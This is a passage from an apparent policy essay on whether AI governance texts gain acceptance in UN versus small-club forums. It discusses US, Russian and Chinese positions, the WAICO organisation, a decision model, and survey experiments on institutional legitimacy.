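Belfield and Sierra Leone's foreign minister both start from the fact that a few countries do most of the building and regulating of AI, but they draw opposite conclusions. The minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world therefore needs a global framework to limit those countries' power over everyone else, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). States that are home to frontier developers could easily write rules that are strict about misuse abroad and lenient about what their own companies do in training. They have a reason not to, since a serious accident would harm their own citizens too. But a country in Track 2 would have no say over which kind of rule it got. Its main way into Track 1 would be to build up its own AI industry, which it fears the leaders' rules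 will prevent.

Supporters of small groups expect good results to persuade other states to accept their rules. This is output legitimacy, and it depends on a track record, which rules against rare disasters are slow to build. Suppose a testing rule halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe then rises from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent, so a sceptical government would learn very little from such a decade about whether the rule worked. If AI capabilities grow as fast as the UN's Panel thinks, governments cannot wait ten years for that evidence.

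Speed is the best reason not to wait for the UN. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, and the General Assembly appointed the members 17 months later. If the small group includes the states where frontier training takes place, its rule can achieve most of its purpose in the meantime, even without other states' approval. Their acceptance becomes essential once many more of them can train dangerous models.

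States that join later may find that they can no longer change the text. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Konstantinos Komaitis argues that governance norms are "sticky" because institutions and technical standards build on them, and that they rarely change to suit latecomers. Countries that joined the trade system late could negotiate their own terms of entry but had to accept the existing agreements. A club could reduce this problem by setting a date to reopen the text and giving newcomers an equal vote when it does. Velasco and colleagues propose a periodic review of the membership criteria, which would not by itself reopen the text.

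A club could also put pressure on states outside it. Belfield suggests an agreement under which states without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips. This would penalize outsiders, much like the tariff in the economist William Nordhaus's model of a climate club. Many states might sign quickly, but the signature of a government that wanted to buy chips would be poor evidence that it had come to see the rule as legitimate.

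### The American objection to the UN

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). He said the way to a better future lay in the "independence and sovereignty of nations", and that too much regulation would concentrate power and make tyranny more likely. He also dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, which is an objection to the content of safety rules rather than to the UN. The next day the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CSIS notes that the United States stayed away, while Microsoft and Meta took part.

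At the same Security Council meeting, Russia's delegate doubted that AI in general fell within the Council's remit and complained that Western states had too many of the 15 seats. Unlike the United States, Russia was objecting to one small UN body, not to the UN as a whole.

The General Assembly had created the scientific panel by consensus, but when it appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States objected, asked for a recorded vote, and lost 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Paraguay also voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did Russia and China, Newsday (2026) reported.

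The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, gave her reasons in a speech that the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026) transcribes. Most of them concerned authority. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the UN had picked the panel's members hastily, behind closed doors and with too little consultation. Russia makes almost word for word the same complaint about the summits on military AI. The UN Secretary-General said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two of the 40 members are American, the maximum for any country, so the United States could hardly say that it had been excluded from the panel.

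Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. It supported the panel and joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said Neznamov's links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The delegate did not question the UN's authority over AI.

The United States, like Russia, objects to the forum. Lovelace said that her government would gladly work with like-minded nations on AI, but that the UN was not the place to do it. Russia rejects summit texts because too few states wrote them, while the United States rejects UN texts partly because its rivals help write them, which will always be the case in a universal body.

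Other governments with strong AI sectors don't share this view of the UN. Britain, South Korea, Australia and the EU all welcomed the panel's members. They do reject particular UN texts. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI discussions by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU objected that the draft tried to steer a separate UN process before talks there had begun, and Canada called its objections mainly procedural, but neither objected on the grounds that the UN may not deal with AI.

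The legitimacy discount counts every state once, so losing the United States barely changes it. Weighting states by computing power gives a very different result, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Suppose it would endorse a text from a club but not the same text from the UN, and every other state would do the reverse. The UN text would then have the support of every state but one, though those states hold only about 25 per cent of that computing power.

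The United States probably wouldn't sign a strict text from a club either. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which was not a UN meeting, Kratsios repeated "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June, at a Washington summit called Pax Silica, the State Department's Jacob Helberg offered partnerships among free-market economies instead of a global framework, IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He also unveiled a declaration that asked governments to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The administration is willing to work through clubs, but so far mainly ones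 that promote AI. In the testing example, it looks more like the member that stops at 10 days than one that would accept 60.

A milder version of the mandate objection predates Trump. Lynch (2024), in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, described a confidential paper in which the United States called new UN panels and processes on AI "premature" and denied that the UN should be at the centre of multilateral work on AI. The Biden administration preferred to strengthen existing agencies. It was still willing to work through the UN, and a month earlier the General Assembly had adopted an American draft resolution on AI with more than 120 co-sponsors. The United States has therefore resisted new UN institutions under both presidents, but its outright rejection of global governance is new.

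One reply to the United States is that neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind anyone. Lovelace answered that the UN agreements behind them point towards regulation. The worry has some basis, because advisory texts do sometimes become rules, but a government could raise the same worry about a club's declaration.

The fear that capable states will write rules to suit themselves is stronger here than for Track 1, because the United States has made something close to that its policy. CSIS explains that the administration wants to set standards in practice by exporting American technology and the standards and governance models that come with it. A country that buys the package takes on rules it did not help write. Selling chips and models may spread those rules faster than any treaty could, but it does little to show that the rules keep anyone safe, and a buyer with few alternatives has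 not really accepted them.

Komaitis directs his warning about latecomers at the United States. It skipped the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, where the other leaders adopted a declaration that tied AI to development, and he thinks it could become a "rule-taker". That seems unlikely in the near term. The declaration is not binding, as he acknowledges, and other countries would probably reopen a text to bring in the state that builds most of the leading models, though they would have much less reason to do so for Sierra Leone.

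## The view that forum objections hide other interests

Russia objects to the military AI summits and the United States to the UN, and each has less influence in the forum it objects to. Sceptics conclude that such objections are usually excuses. They think a state that dislikes a rule, or the country behind it, complains about the process because that is easier than attacking the content.

A government that objects to the content of a testing rule needs experts who can explain what is wrong with it, and it risks looking careless about safety. The drafters may also fix the disputed clause and ask the government again to accept the rule. A complaint that the rule was drafted in closed meetings requires no technical staff, and the drafters can hardly answer it without starting over. It also appeals to governments that like the rule but were left out of the drafting.

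Russia's record gives some support to the view that objections to a forum hide other interests. Russia opposed the REAIM texts and also the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI, which every state had a chance to shape. Russia could reply that it prefers the expert group under a weapons treaty, which works by consensus and so gives Russia a veto. That preference may be sincere, but using a universal body was evidently not enough to win Russia's support.

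### A model of the decision

A simple model helps to show how much a refusal can reveal. Suppose that a state endorses a text when

v + wL + s − c > 0

Here v is the value the state sees in the text, L is how legitimate it considers the forum, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight it gives to legitimacy. The variable s is its relation to the sponsor, which is positive for a friend and negative for a rival, and c is what the state would lose by signing.

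Three hypothetical states each have w = 4. Each rates a club's legitimacy at 0.25 and the UN's at 0.75, so wL is 1 for the club and 3 for the UN.

| State | v | s | c | Total at the club | Total at the UN | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | Signs in both |
| B | 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | Signs only at the UN |
| C | 1 | −3 | 3 | −4 | −2 | Signs in neither |

All three states care equally about legitimacy, but moving the text to the UN changes only B's decision. The move adds 2 points, which is enough only for a state whose total at the club was above −2 and no higher than 0. The legitimacy discount is therefore large only if many states are close to zero or give legitimacy a lot of weight. State C can object to closed doors just as B does, and even sincerely, but it would refuse the text at the UN too. For a government with the American view of the UN, L is lower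 at the UN than at a club, so the move subtracts points.

If an observer knows only that a state refused a club's text and blamed the forum, at least three different states fit that description.

| Real obstacle | v | wL | s | c | Total | What would win the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | The same text from the UN (wL rises to 3) |
| Content | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | A text it likes better (v rises to 2) |
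| Sponsor | 2 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −1 | A neutral sponsor (s rises to 0) |

Each change brings the total to 2. Until someone tries one, the refusal shows only that the total is zero or less, which isn't enough to work out the several unknown values that make it up.

Even if a state later signed at the UN, some doubt would remain. Once the General Assembly has adopted a text, many states associate it less with the country that proposed it, so s may rise along with L. But the 57 votes against a Russian draft on AI in November 2026 suggest that sponsors still matter at the UN. The terms also affect one another, because a government that can't assess a text may judge v by the text's sponsor.

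### Picking a forum for its results

Political scientists studying other subjects have often found that governments choose forums for the outcomes they expect. *Forum shopping* means choosing the most favorable of several bodies that could handle a matter. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied countries that belong both to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and to a regional trade agreement. These countries can file a complaint regionally, at the WTO or not at all. Busch argued that a country considers the precedent as well as the likely ruling, because a WTO ruling affects all its trade relations and a regional one affects only some. A country might therefore avoid a forum where it would win if others could later use the ruling against it.

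The United States has a similar worry about what the UN's scientific panel might lead to, although a report by 40 experts sets a much weaker precedent than a trade ruling.

In *regime shifting*, states move rule-making to a body with a more favourable mandate or voting system, and use the new rules to challenge the old ones. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, take the term from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer and illustrate it with patents. In the late 1970s American companies began to press for stronger patent protection in developing countries. They took the request to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency where each country has one vote, but developing countries resisted because they wanted lower standards for themselves. The United States and other rich countries then moved the subject into the world trade talks, where they could tie it to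 tariff cuts. Developing countries accepted the resulting agreement, TRIPS, in 1994 because they feared exclusion from the new trade system. Some of them later raised their objections to it in bodies that deal with public health, biodiversity and human rights.

Neither side in that dispute seems to have cared much about a forum for its own sake. Rich countries left the forum where they could be outvoted, and developing countries later looked for ones closer to their interests. The case also suggests that states can endorse a rule very widely even when it has little legitimacy, if the penalty for refusing is large enough. In the model, this penalty lowers c and can even make it negative.

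States can also build a new institution, which Morse and Keohane call *competitive regime creation*. They expect such contests when a coalition can't change an existing body from within and has an alternative outside it. The existing body may still fail to adapt, either because its members doubt the coalition's threat or because some of them block reform. Morse and Keohane add that one reason members doubt the threat is that a coalition has an incentive to exaggerate its alternatives. They count a new institution as a challenger only if its rules or practices conflict with or significantly modify those of the old one.

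### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, is the obvious candidate in AI. China proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a response to the global South's call to bridge the digital divide. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

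AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) noted that for a year no other government formally announced that it would join. Then, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The UN Secretary-General attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed two weeks later. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists these 37 members.

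| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
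| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that there were 38 by mid-August. Ratification has been slower. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua.

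No member of the G7 or the European Union is among the 37. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the signing, so many governments sent someone to Shanghai without joining. India is the most interesting absentee, because the four other original members of BRICS all signed. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignment as possible reasons, but this is a columnist's guess, not a statement from the Indian government.

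The clearest reason on record for staying out of WAICO is the American objection to its sponsor, China. The United States leads its own club, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and minerals. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed a related American statement in June. The draft warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" and added, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It did not name China, and Stanciuc noted that it was still unsent in mid-August. But in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by ChinaTechNews, an American official said it was difficult to see how a trusted partner could also join an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". For a country that relies on American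 chips, such a letter would make joining WAICO riskier without affecting WAICO's legitimacy.

Kazakhstan had joined both groups, the only country to do so according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. Assel Bitabar writes in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. Access to technology raises v whoever wrote the text, while the case for inclusion is about having a say in the rules.

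WAICO only partly fits Morse and Keohane's idea of a challenger. The guidelines Ma mentioned in 2025 are not among the three priorities SESEC lists, which are building capacity, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN. WAICO has a different purpose from the G7 and the OECD, but so far it has no rules of its own that could conflict with theirs.

Russia has complained about norms being made in narrow circles, yet it joined WAICO, which began with far fewer countries than the REAIM summit in Seoul. The number of participants therefore can't be what mattered to Russia. Russia could reply that WAICO is open to any state and gave it a seat, which Seoul did not. Sceptics would point out that China is also a much friendlier sponsor, and we can't tell from this one case which explanation is right.

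### Closed forums and the texts they write

A study of 15 AI instruments and institutions helps to explain why the motives are so hard to separate. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored each from public documents, before WAICO's founding agreement existed. They rated how strongly it emphasises several principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, and combined the ratings:

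orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored the breadth of membership, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to all. Some of their results were:

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 |
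| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

All eight Western-led cases in the full set score below zero on orientation, and none is open to everyone. The four cases that are open to all score zero or higher. A government that dislikes texts about rights and safety will therefore usually meet them in forums it has grounds to call exclusive. Because v and L are both low for these texts, even a long series of refusals may not show which of them mattered. The BRICS statement is more useful for separating the two, because it comes from a club but has the same orientation score as WAICO. If an outsider said it refused G7 texts because a club wrote them, but welcomed the BRICS statement, its real objection would probably be to something other than club authorship.

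Guey and colleagues' main conclusion is that WAICO would fill a gap, since no existing organisation combined open membership with a strong focus on sovereignty and development. That conclusion depends somewhat on their cutoff for a strong focus, which includes China's own 2023 initiative at +1.5 but excludes UNESCO's recommendation at +1.0. The index also has three positive terms and two negative ones, so a text that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 instead of 0. Guey and colleagues did not test whether independent coders would agree on the scores, and they scored WAICO on its promises but several of the others on negotiated legal texts. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and both China and Brazil became founding members of WAICO. None of this makes the scores wrong, but someone without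 a connection to a founding member should repeat the coding.

Before anyone had signed, they predicted that WAICO's members would be mostly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies, that its founding agreement would set no political test for entry, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI. The early record fits these predictions. Only four of the first 37 members (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had signed the Bletchley Declaration, SESEC confirms that any state may join, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are among the few members that also belong to the Global Partnership. But the same pattern would appear if states had joined because membership was open to all, to get Chinese training and technology, or out of friendship with China.

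### A dialogue of two

China has also accepted a much smaller forum, the new China–US AI Dialogue. On 28 September 2026 a reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that a bilateral channel was closer to the American model, and asked whether China had changed its position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk with the United States through an intergovernmental one, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

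Sceptics will be a little unfair to China when they say that it recommends the UN to everyone and then deals directly with the country that matters most to it. Two states that discuss their own systems are not writing rules for others, and nobody thinks that a commitment to the UN forbids diplomacy. The Dialogue would be a real problem for China's position if the two governments agreed on safety rules there and then asked the rest of the world to sign them, because China criticises clubs for doing the same.

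### An excuse has to be believable

Defenders of forum objections can accept most of this evidence, because showing that a government has an interest in refusing doesn't show that its stated reason is false. Governments have mixed motives, and the model allows for them. A state can dislike the sponsor, doubt the text and still care who wrote it. State B in the example had a poor relationship with the sponsor, but its decision depended on the forum.

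An excuse also works only if someone finds it credible. If no government or public cared who wrote the rules, complaining about closed negotiations would not win allies or spare anyone embarrassment. The popularity of forum objections is therefore evidence that some audience takes them seriously, even if the speaker does not. Morse and Keohane similarly observe that even powerful states often challenge an institution through another multilateral body, partly to gain legitimacy for the challenge. But the audience for forum objections may consist of other governments that want to use the same excuse, and even a sincere audience is not evidence that the speaker is sincere.

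Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a state's dissatisfaction than speeches. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* sets out the theory that contesting an institution lowers everyone's gains from cooperation in the short run, so a group willing to accept that loss shows that it is serious. This can break a deadlock and lead to better cooperation later. By that standard, founding an organisation in Shanghai is stronger evidence of China's dissatisfaction than another speech about the UN would be, but it doesn't show whether China is dissatisfied with the process, the content or its own share of influence.

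A government that objects to a forum on principle can also find that principle hard to abandon later, even if the objection was insincere. After years of calling the UN the main channel, China had to explain why it was holding bilateral talks with the United States. It would also find it harder to reject a strict UN text on AI safety by objecting to the process.

### How to tell an excuse from a reason

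The two views predict different behaviour when one part of the situation changes and the rest stays the same.

| What changes | If the forum was the obstacle | If the forum was an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| A universal body adopts the same text | The state endorses it | The state finds a new objection |
| A friendly country forms a club that is just as closed | The state objects again | The state signs |
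| The club reopens its draft and offers an equal seat | The state joins the drafting and may sign the result | The state stays away or raises its demands |
| The club weakens the text but remains closed | The state still refuses | The state signs |

The tests are reversed for a state like the United States, which objects to the UN. If the forum is its real objection, it should sign when a club of its allies adopts the wording of a UN text it rejected.

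An objection to the forum is also more believable if a government raises it before seeing a draft than if it does so only after losing an argument about the content. But an early objection could still come from rivalry with the sponsor, because a government usually knows who the sponsor is from the start.

One state's behaviour would not be conclusive, since its government or its relations with the sponsor may have changed. With many states, we can see which ones switch when a text moves to the UN. If the forum's legitimacy is the reason, the new signatures should come mostly from states that were lukewarm about the text, like B, and rarely from those that strongly opposed it, like C. If strong opponents switch just as readily, it is more likely that someone softened the wording or offered them something in return.

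## What surveys and experiments show about forums and acceptance

Survey researchers can get close to isolating a forum's effect by asking people about invented cases. In a *vignette experiment*, they give randomly chosen groups slightly different descriptions and compare the answers. In a *conjoint experiment*, each respondent compares pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, and the researchers estimate how much each feature adds to support.

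### Climate clubs

Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, ran conjoint experiments on climate clubs with nationally representative samples in the United States and India. The UNFCCC is the UN climate treaty, under which nearly all states negotiate. Respondents tended to show little support for agreements among small groups of countries in themselves, but support rose with certain designs, especially when only members received certain benefits and countries outside the club faced sanctions.

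This is evidence that a club reduces public support somewhat, but it comes from two countries that would probably belong to any useful climate club, so their citizens were not objecting to being excluded. The sanctions that remedy this loss of support don't work through legitimacy either, and they might well make the club less popular in the countries that face them.

A forum can include every government and still seem too closed if it leaves out civil society groups. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, described an experiment in which adding these groups to the UN climate talks substantially raised people's ratings of the talks' legitimacy.

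### Procedure and performance

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most respondents read one favourable sentence about an international body, for example that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "responds on time to financial crises". Everyone, including a control group that read nothing, then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. The survey had three rounds, on the UN's handling of military conflict, the UN's handling of climate change, and the IMF.

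| What the sentence told respondents | Type | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The body strengthens democracy in affected countries | Performance | 0.528 |
| It acts on time | Procedure | 0.460 |
| It meets in public | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Performance | 0.383 |
| Its actions are effective | Performance | 0.368 |
| All countries have an equal say | Procedure | 0.256 |

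The three sentences about procedure raised confidence by an average of 0.38 points, and the three about performance raised it by an average of 0.43. On this evidence, input and output legitimacy matter about equally, and a single sentence about either has only a small effect.

The sentence about an equal say comes closest to the case for a universal body, and it had the smallest effect. The effect was statistically significant only when all three rounds were combined, which counts against a large legitimacy discount. But some respondents may have learned nothing from the sentence because they already assumed that countries have an equal say at the UN. Others may have disbelieved the sentence because they knew that rich countries have more votes at the IMF.

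In the climate round, none of the six sentences made a significant difference. One explanation that Dellmuth and colleagues consider is that the UN climate body has very little authority, so people ask less of it. This fits Scharpf's view that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. If this explanation is right, people may care little about who sits on an AI advisory panel but much more about who runs a body that could stop a training run.

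Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, turned to a conjoint design, with samples of 2,044 people in Germany and 2,048 in the United States. Each respondent compared four pairs of invented organisations and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. The main results, for respondents who passed an attention check, included these:

| Change in the organisation | United States | Germany |
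|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only the powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Information about its decision-making is public, instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| It benefits all countries equally, instead of some more than others | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems, instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over member countries, instead of limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

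In this study, procedure matters more than performance. The wording probably explains part of the difference from the earlier study, which compared positive information with no information, while this one compared positive information with negative. "Only the powerful countries have a say" is also harsher than any club's description of itself. The top row shows the effect of giving citizens a say, which neither the G7 nor the UN does.

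The bottom row bears on the mandate objection. Americans had less confidence in an organisation with extensive power over its members, so their government's warnings about "centralized control" of AI reflect a concern that some of the public shares. Germans reacted almost as strongly, but their government has not rejected the UN's role in AI. In both countries, giving the organisation "some" power rather than limited power did not reduce confidence. An earlier American experiment by Brilé Anderson, Thomas Bernauer and Aya Kachi found that even large shifts of authority to the global level made no significant difference on average, so the evidence conflicts.

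No single feature changed people's confidence much. Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted average confidence for the least and most attractive combinations of purpose, power, procedure and performance. In the United States, it was about 4.3 for the least attractive combination and 6 for the most attractive, and in Germany it was 4.2 and 5.9.

### Can good results make up for a poor process?

Supporters of small groups hope that a rule that works will win over people who dislike how it was made. Bernauer and other colleagues tested a version of this in three survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, with samples of 3,000, on air pollution that crosses European borders. Both process and results affected support. The prospect of good results hardly changed how people judged the process, and people were less tolerant of poor results when the process was also poor. People may therefore be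 less patient with a club that gets its rule wrong than with a UN body that makes the same mistake.

Wide participation can also win support for a policy just by making it work better. In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. They told half that their own country would introduce it, and the other half that other major economies would do so as well.

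| What respondents learned about the tax's effects | Support if the country acts alone | Support if others join |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 59% |
| It will avoid most of the damage from climate change | 57% | 62% |
| It will avoid little of the damage | Almost no difference between the two | |

The 6 points show that moving a text to the UN could also raise support because people value the text itself more when they expect more countries to comply. They are not a legitimacy discount, since the other economies in this experiment carry out the policy but participants are not told who drafted it. In the model of a state's decision, the effect raises v and does not change L.

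Bechtel and colleagues also ran a conjoint experiment that added the United States. Support fell by 17 points when the monthly cost to households went from low to high. That drop is nearly three times the gain in support from having other economies join, although the two designs differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Who should govern AI

The best recent evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in aim (safety or innovation), in who would write the rules (governments or technology firms) and in level (national or international).

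Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only roughly 3 points each and varied a lot by country. Respondents in every country preferred safety, and the preference was statistically significant everywhere except China.

| Country | Preferred level | Preferred rule-maker |
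|---|---|---|
| Brazil | International | Technology firms, slightly |
| China | National | Governments |
| Germany | International | Governments |
| India | International | No clear preference |
| South Africa | International | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | International | Governments |
| United States | No clear preference | Governments |

China's government calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, but Chinese respondents would rather have national rules, so public demand probably doesn't explain Beijing's position. The right-hand column gives reason not to assume that people in developing countries resent rules written by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to private rule-makers where the state is less equipped to govern a complex technology.

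The survey doesn't compare the UN with a smaller club of states such as the G7. A G7 code and a General Assembly resolution would both count as "international", so respondents couldn't show a preference between them. The preference for international rules was clearest for military AI, which is also where Russia has objected most strongly to the choice of forum.

### What elites think

Evidence from elites, who are closer than ordinary citizens to the people who decide, supports the forum objection less. In *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, Tallberg and Verhaegen surveyed political and societal elites in six countries about eight international institutions. If having a say in an institution makes people see it as more legitimate, respondents from countries with little say should think less of it. Tallberg and Verhaegen found "only limited support"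 for this link.

The survey did not use random assignment, so other differences between the countries could hide a real effect. Rising and established powers also have more say than most states, and the theory might work better for states such as Barbados or Sierra Leone. But rising powers often complain about seats and votes in their diplomacy, so their elites seem the most likely to show the pattern.

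Surveys that simply ask elites about an institution's procedures have a different weakness. *Elite attitudes toward global governance*, by Scholte, Tallberg and Verhaegen, reports both elites' confidence in global governance and their assessments of its institutions' features. Where the two are correlated, it is hard to tell which led to the other, because someone who already likes an institution may rate it as fair for that reason.

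### From public opinion to a signature

Foreign ministries and leaders decide whether a state endorses a text, and none of these respondents was making that decision. Officials have to consider legal advice, instructions and allies. They also know who wrote the text, whereas most citizens would never learn this unless a researcher told them.

The choice of countries is a second problem. The citizen surveys that name their countries cover nine: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, the Philippines, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine were party to at least one of the AI initiatives that the UN's Advisory Body counted, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about people in countries that were party to none.

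Public opinion could still influence a government's decision. A treaty usually needs ratification, and voters or legislators can block it, as French and Dutch voters did with the European constitution in 2005. Most AI texts are declarations, which a minister can sign without anyone else's approval, but a leader may still worry that opponents will attack the signature as submission to foreigners. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that politicians who criticise international bodies for their power or purpose appeal to concerns that people do have. Procedure also affected opinion in the same experiment, which suggests that people would respond to complaints about powerful countries deciding everything too.

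Elites can influence acceptance more directly, because they advise ministers, run the companies that would have to comply and often become officials themselves. Opinion may also matter after a state signs an agreement, when the government needs to pass a national law and companies need to follow it. Lundgren and Tallberg expect more compliance with rules that match public preferences, but their experiment measured only preferences. All these forms of influence are probably weaker where governments don't face competitive elections, as in Russia and China, two of the most persistent critics of Western-led forums.

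### An experiment on officials

A direct test of the discount would question the officials in foreign and technology ministries and in missions to the UN who write the advice on whether to sign. Similar experiments are feasible with senior people. David Skarbek and two colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which elites in ten Latin American countries evaluated designs drawn from 5,500 possible arrangements for local climate policy.

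Every official would read the same one-page declaration, which might ask governments to require independent testing of frontier models before release. Every version would have the same legal force and ask for the same signature, and every official would get the same briefing on what it meant. Officials would first rate the content without knowing its origin. They would then be told, at random, either that a club of 20 countries had written it without their own country and was now inviting them to sign, or that the UN General Assembly had adopted it. They would also be told, at random, that the main sponsor was a friendly or a rival country. Finally, they would say whether they would advise their government to sign.

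Suppose the shares who say yes are these (the numbers are invented):

| Main sponsor | Club text | UN text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly country | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Rival country | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Average | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |

The average difference estimates the discount, D, at 12.5 points. Most of that discount comes from texts sponsored by a rival, so in this example the UN helps mainly by making the sponsor matter less. The first rating would also show whether the officials who change their answer were mostly lukewarm to begin with, as we would expect if legitimacy affects their answers.

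The sample would have to be fairly large. If half the officials would sign the club's text, researchers would need about 385 officials in each forum group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point discount at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That makes 770 in all, or about four from each UN member state. Detecting a 20-point discount would take about 90 in each group. Asking each official about many texts would reduce these numbers, but the official would soon notice what was changing from text to text.

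Officials may repeat their government's public line when a question mentions the UN, even if they answer anonymously. Researchers could separately analyze answers from officials whose governments have never taken a position on where AI rules should be made, since these officials have no line to repeat. Ministers could still overrule their officials' advice for reasons that no questionnaire would capture.

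## Arms control and space: does moving a text to the UN win more states

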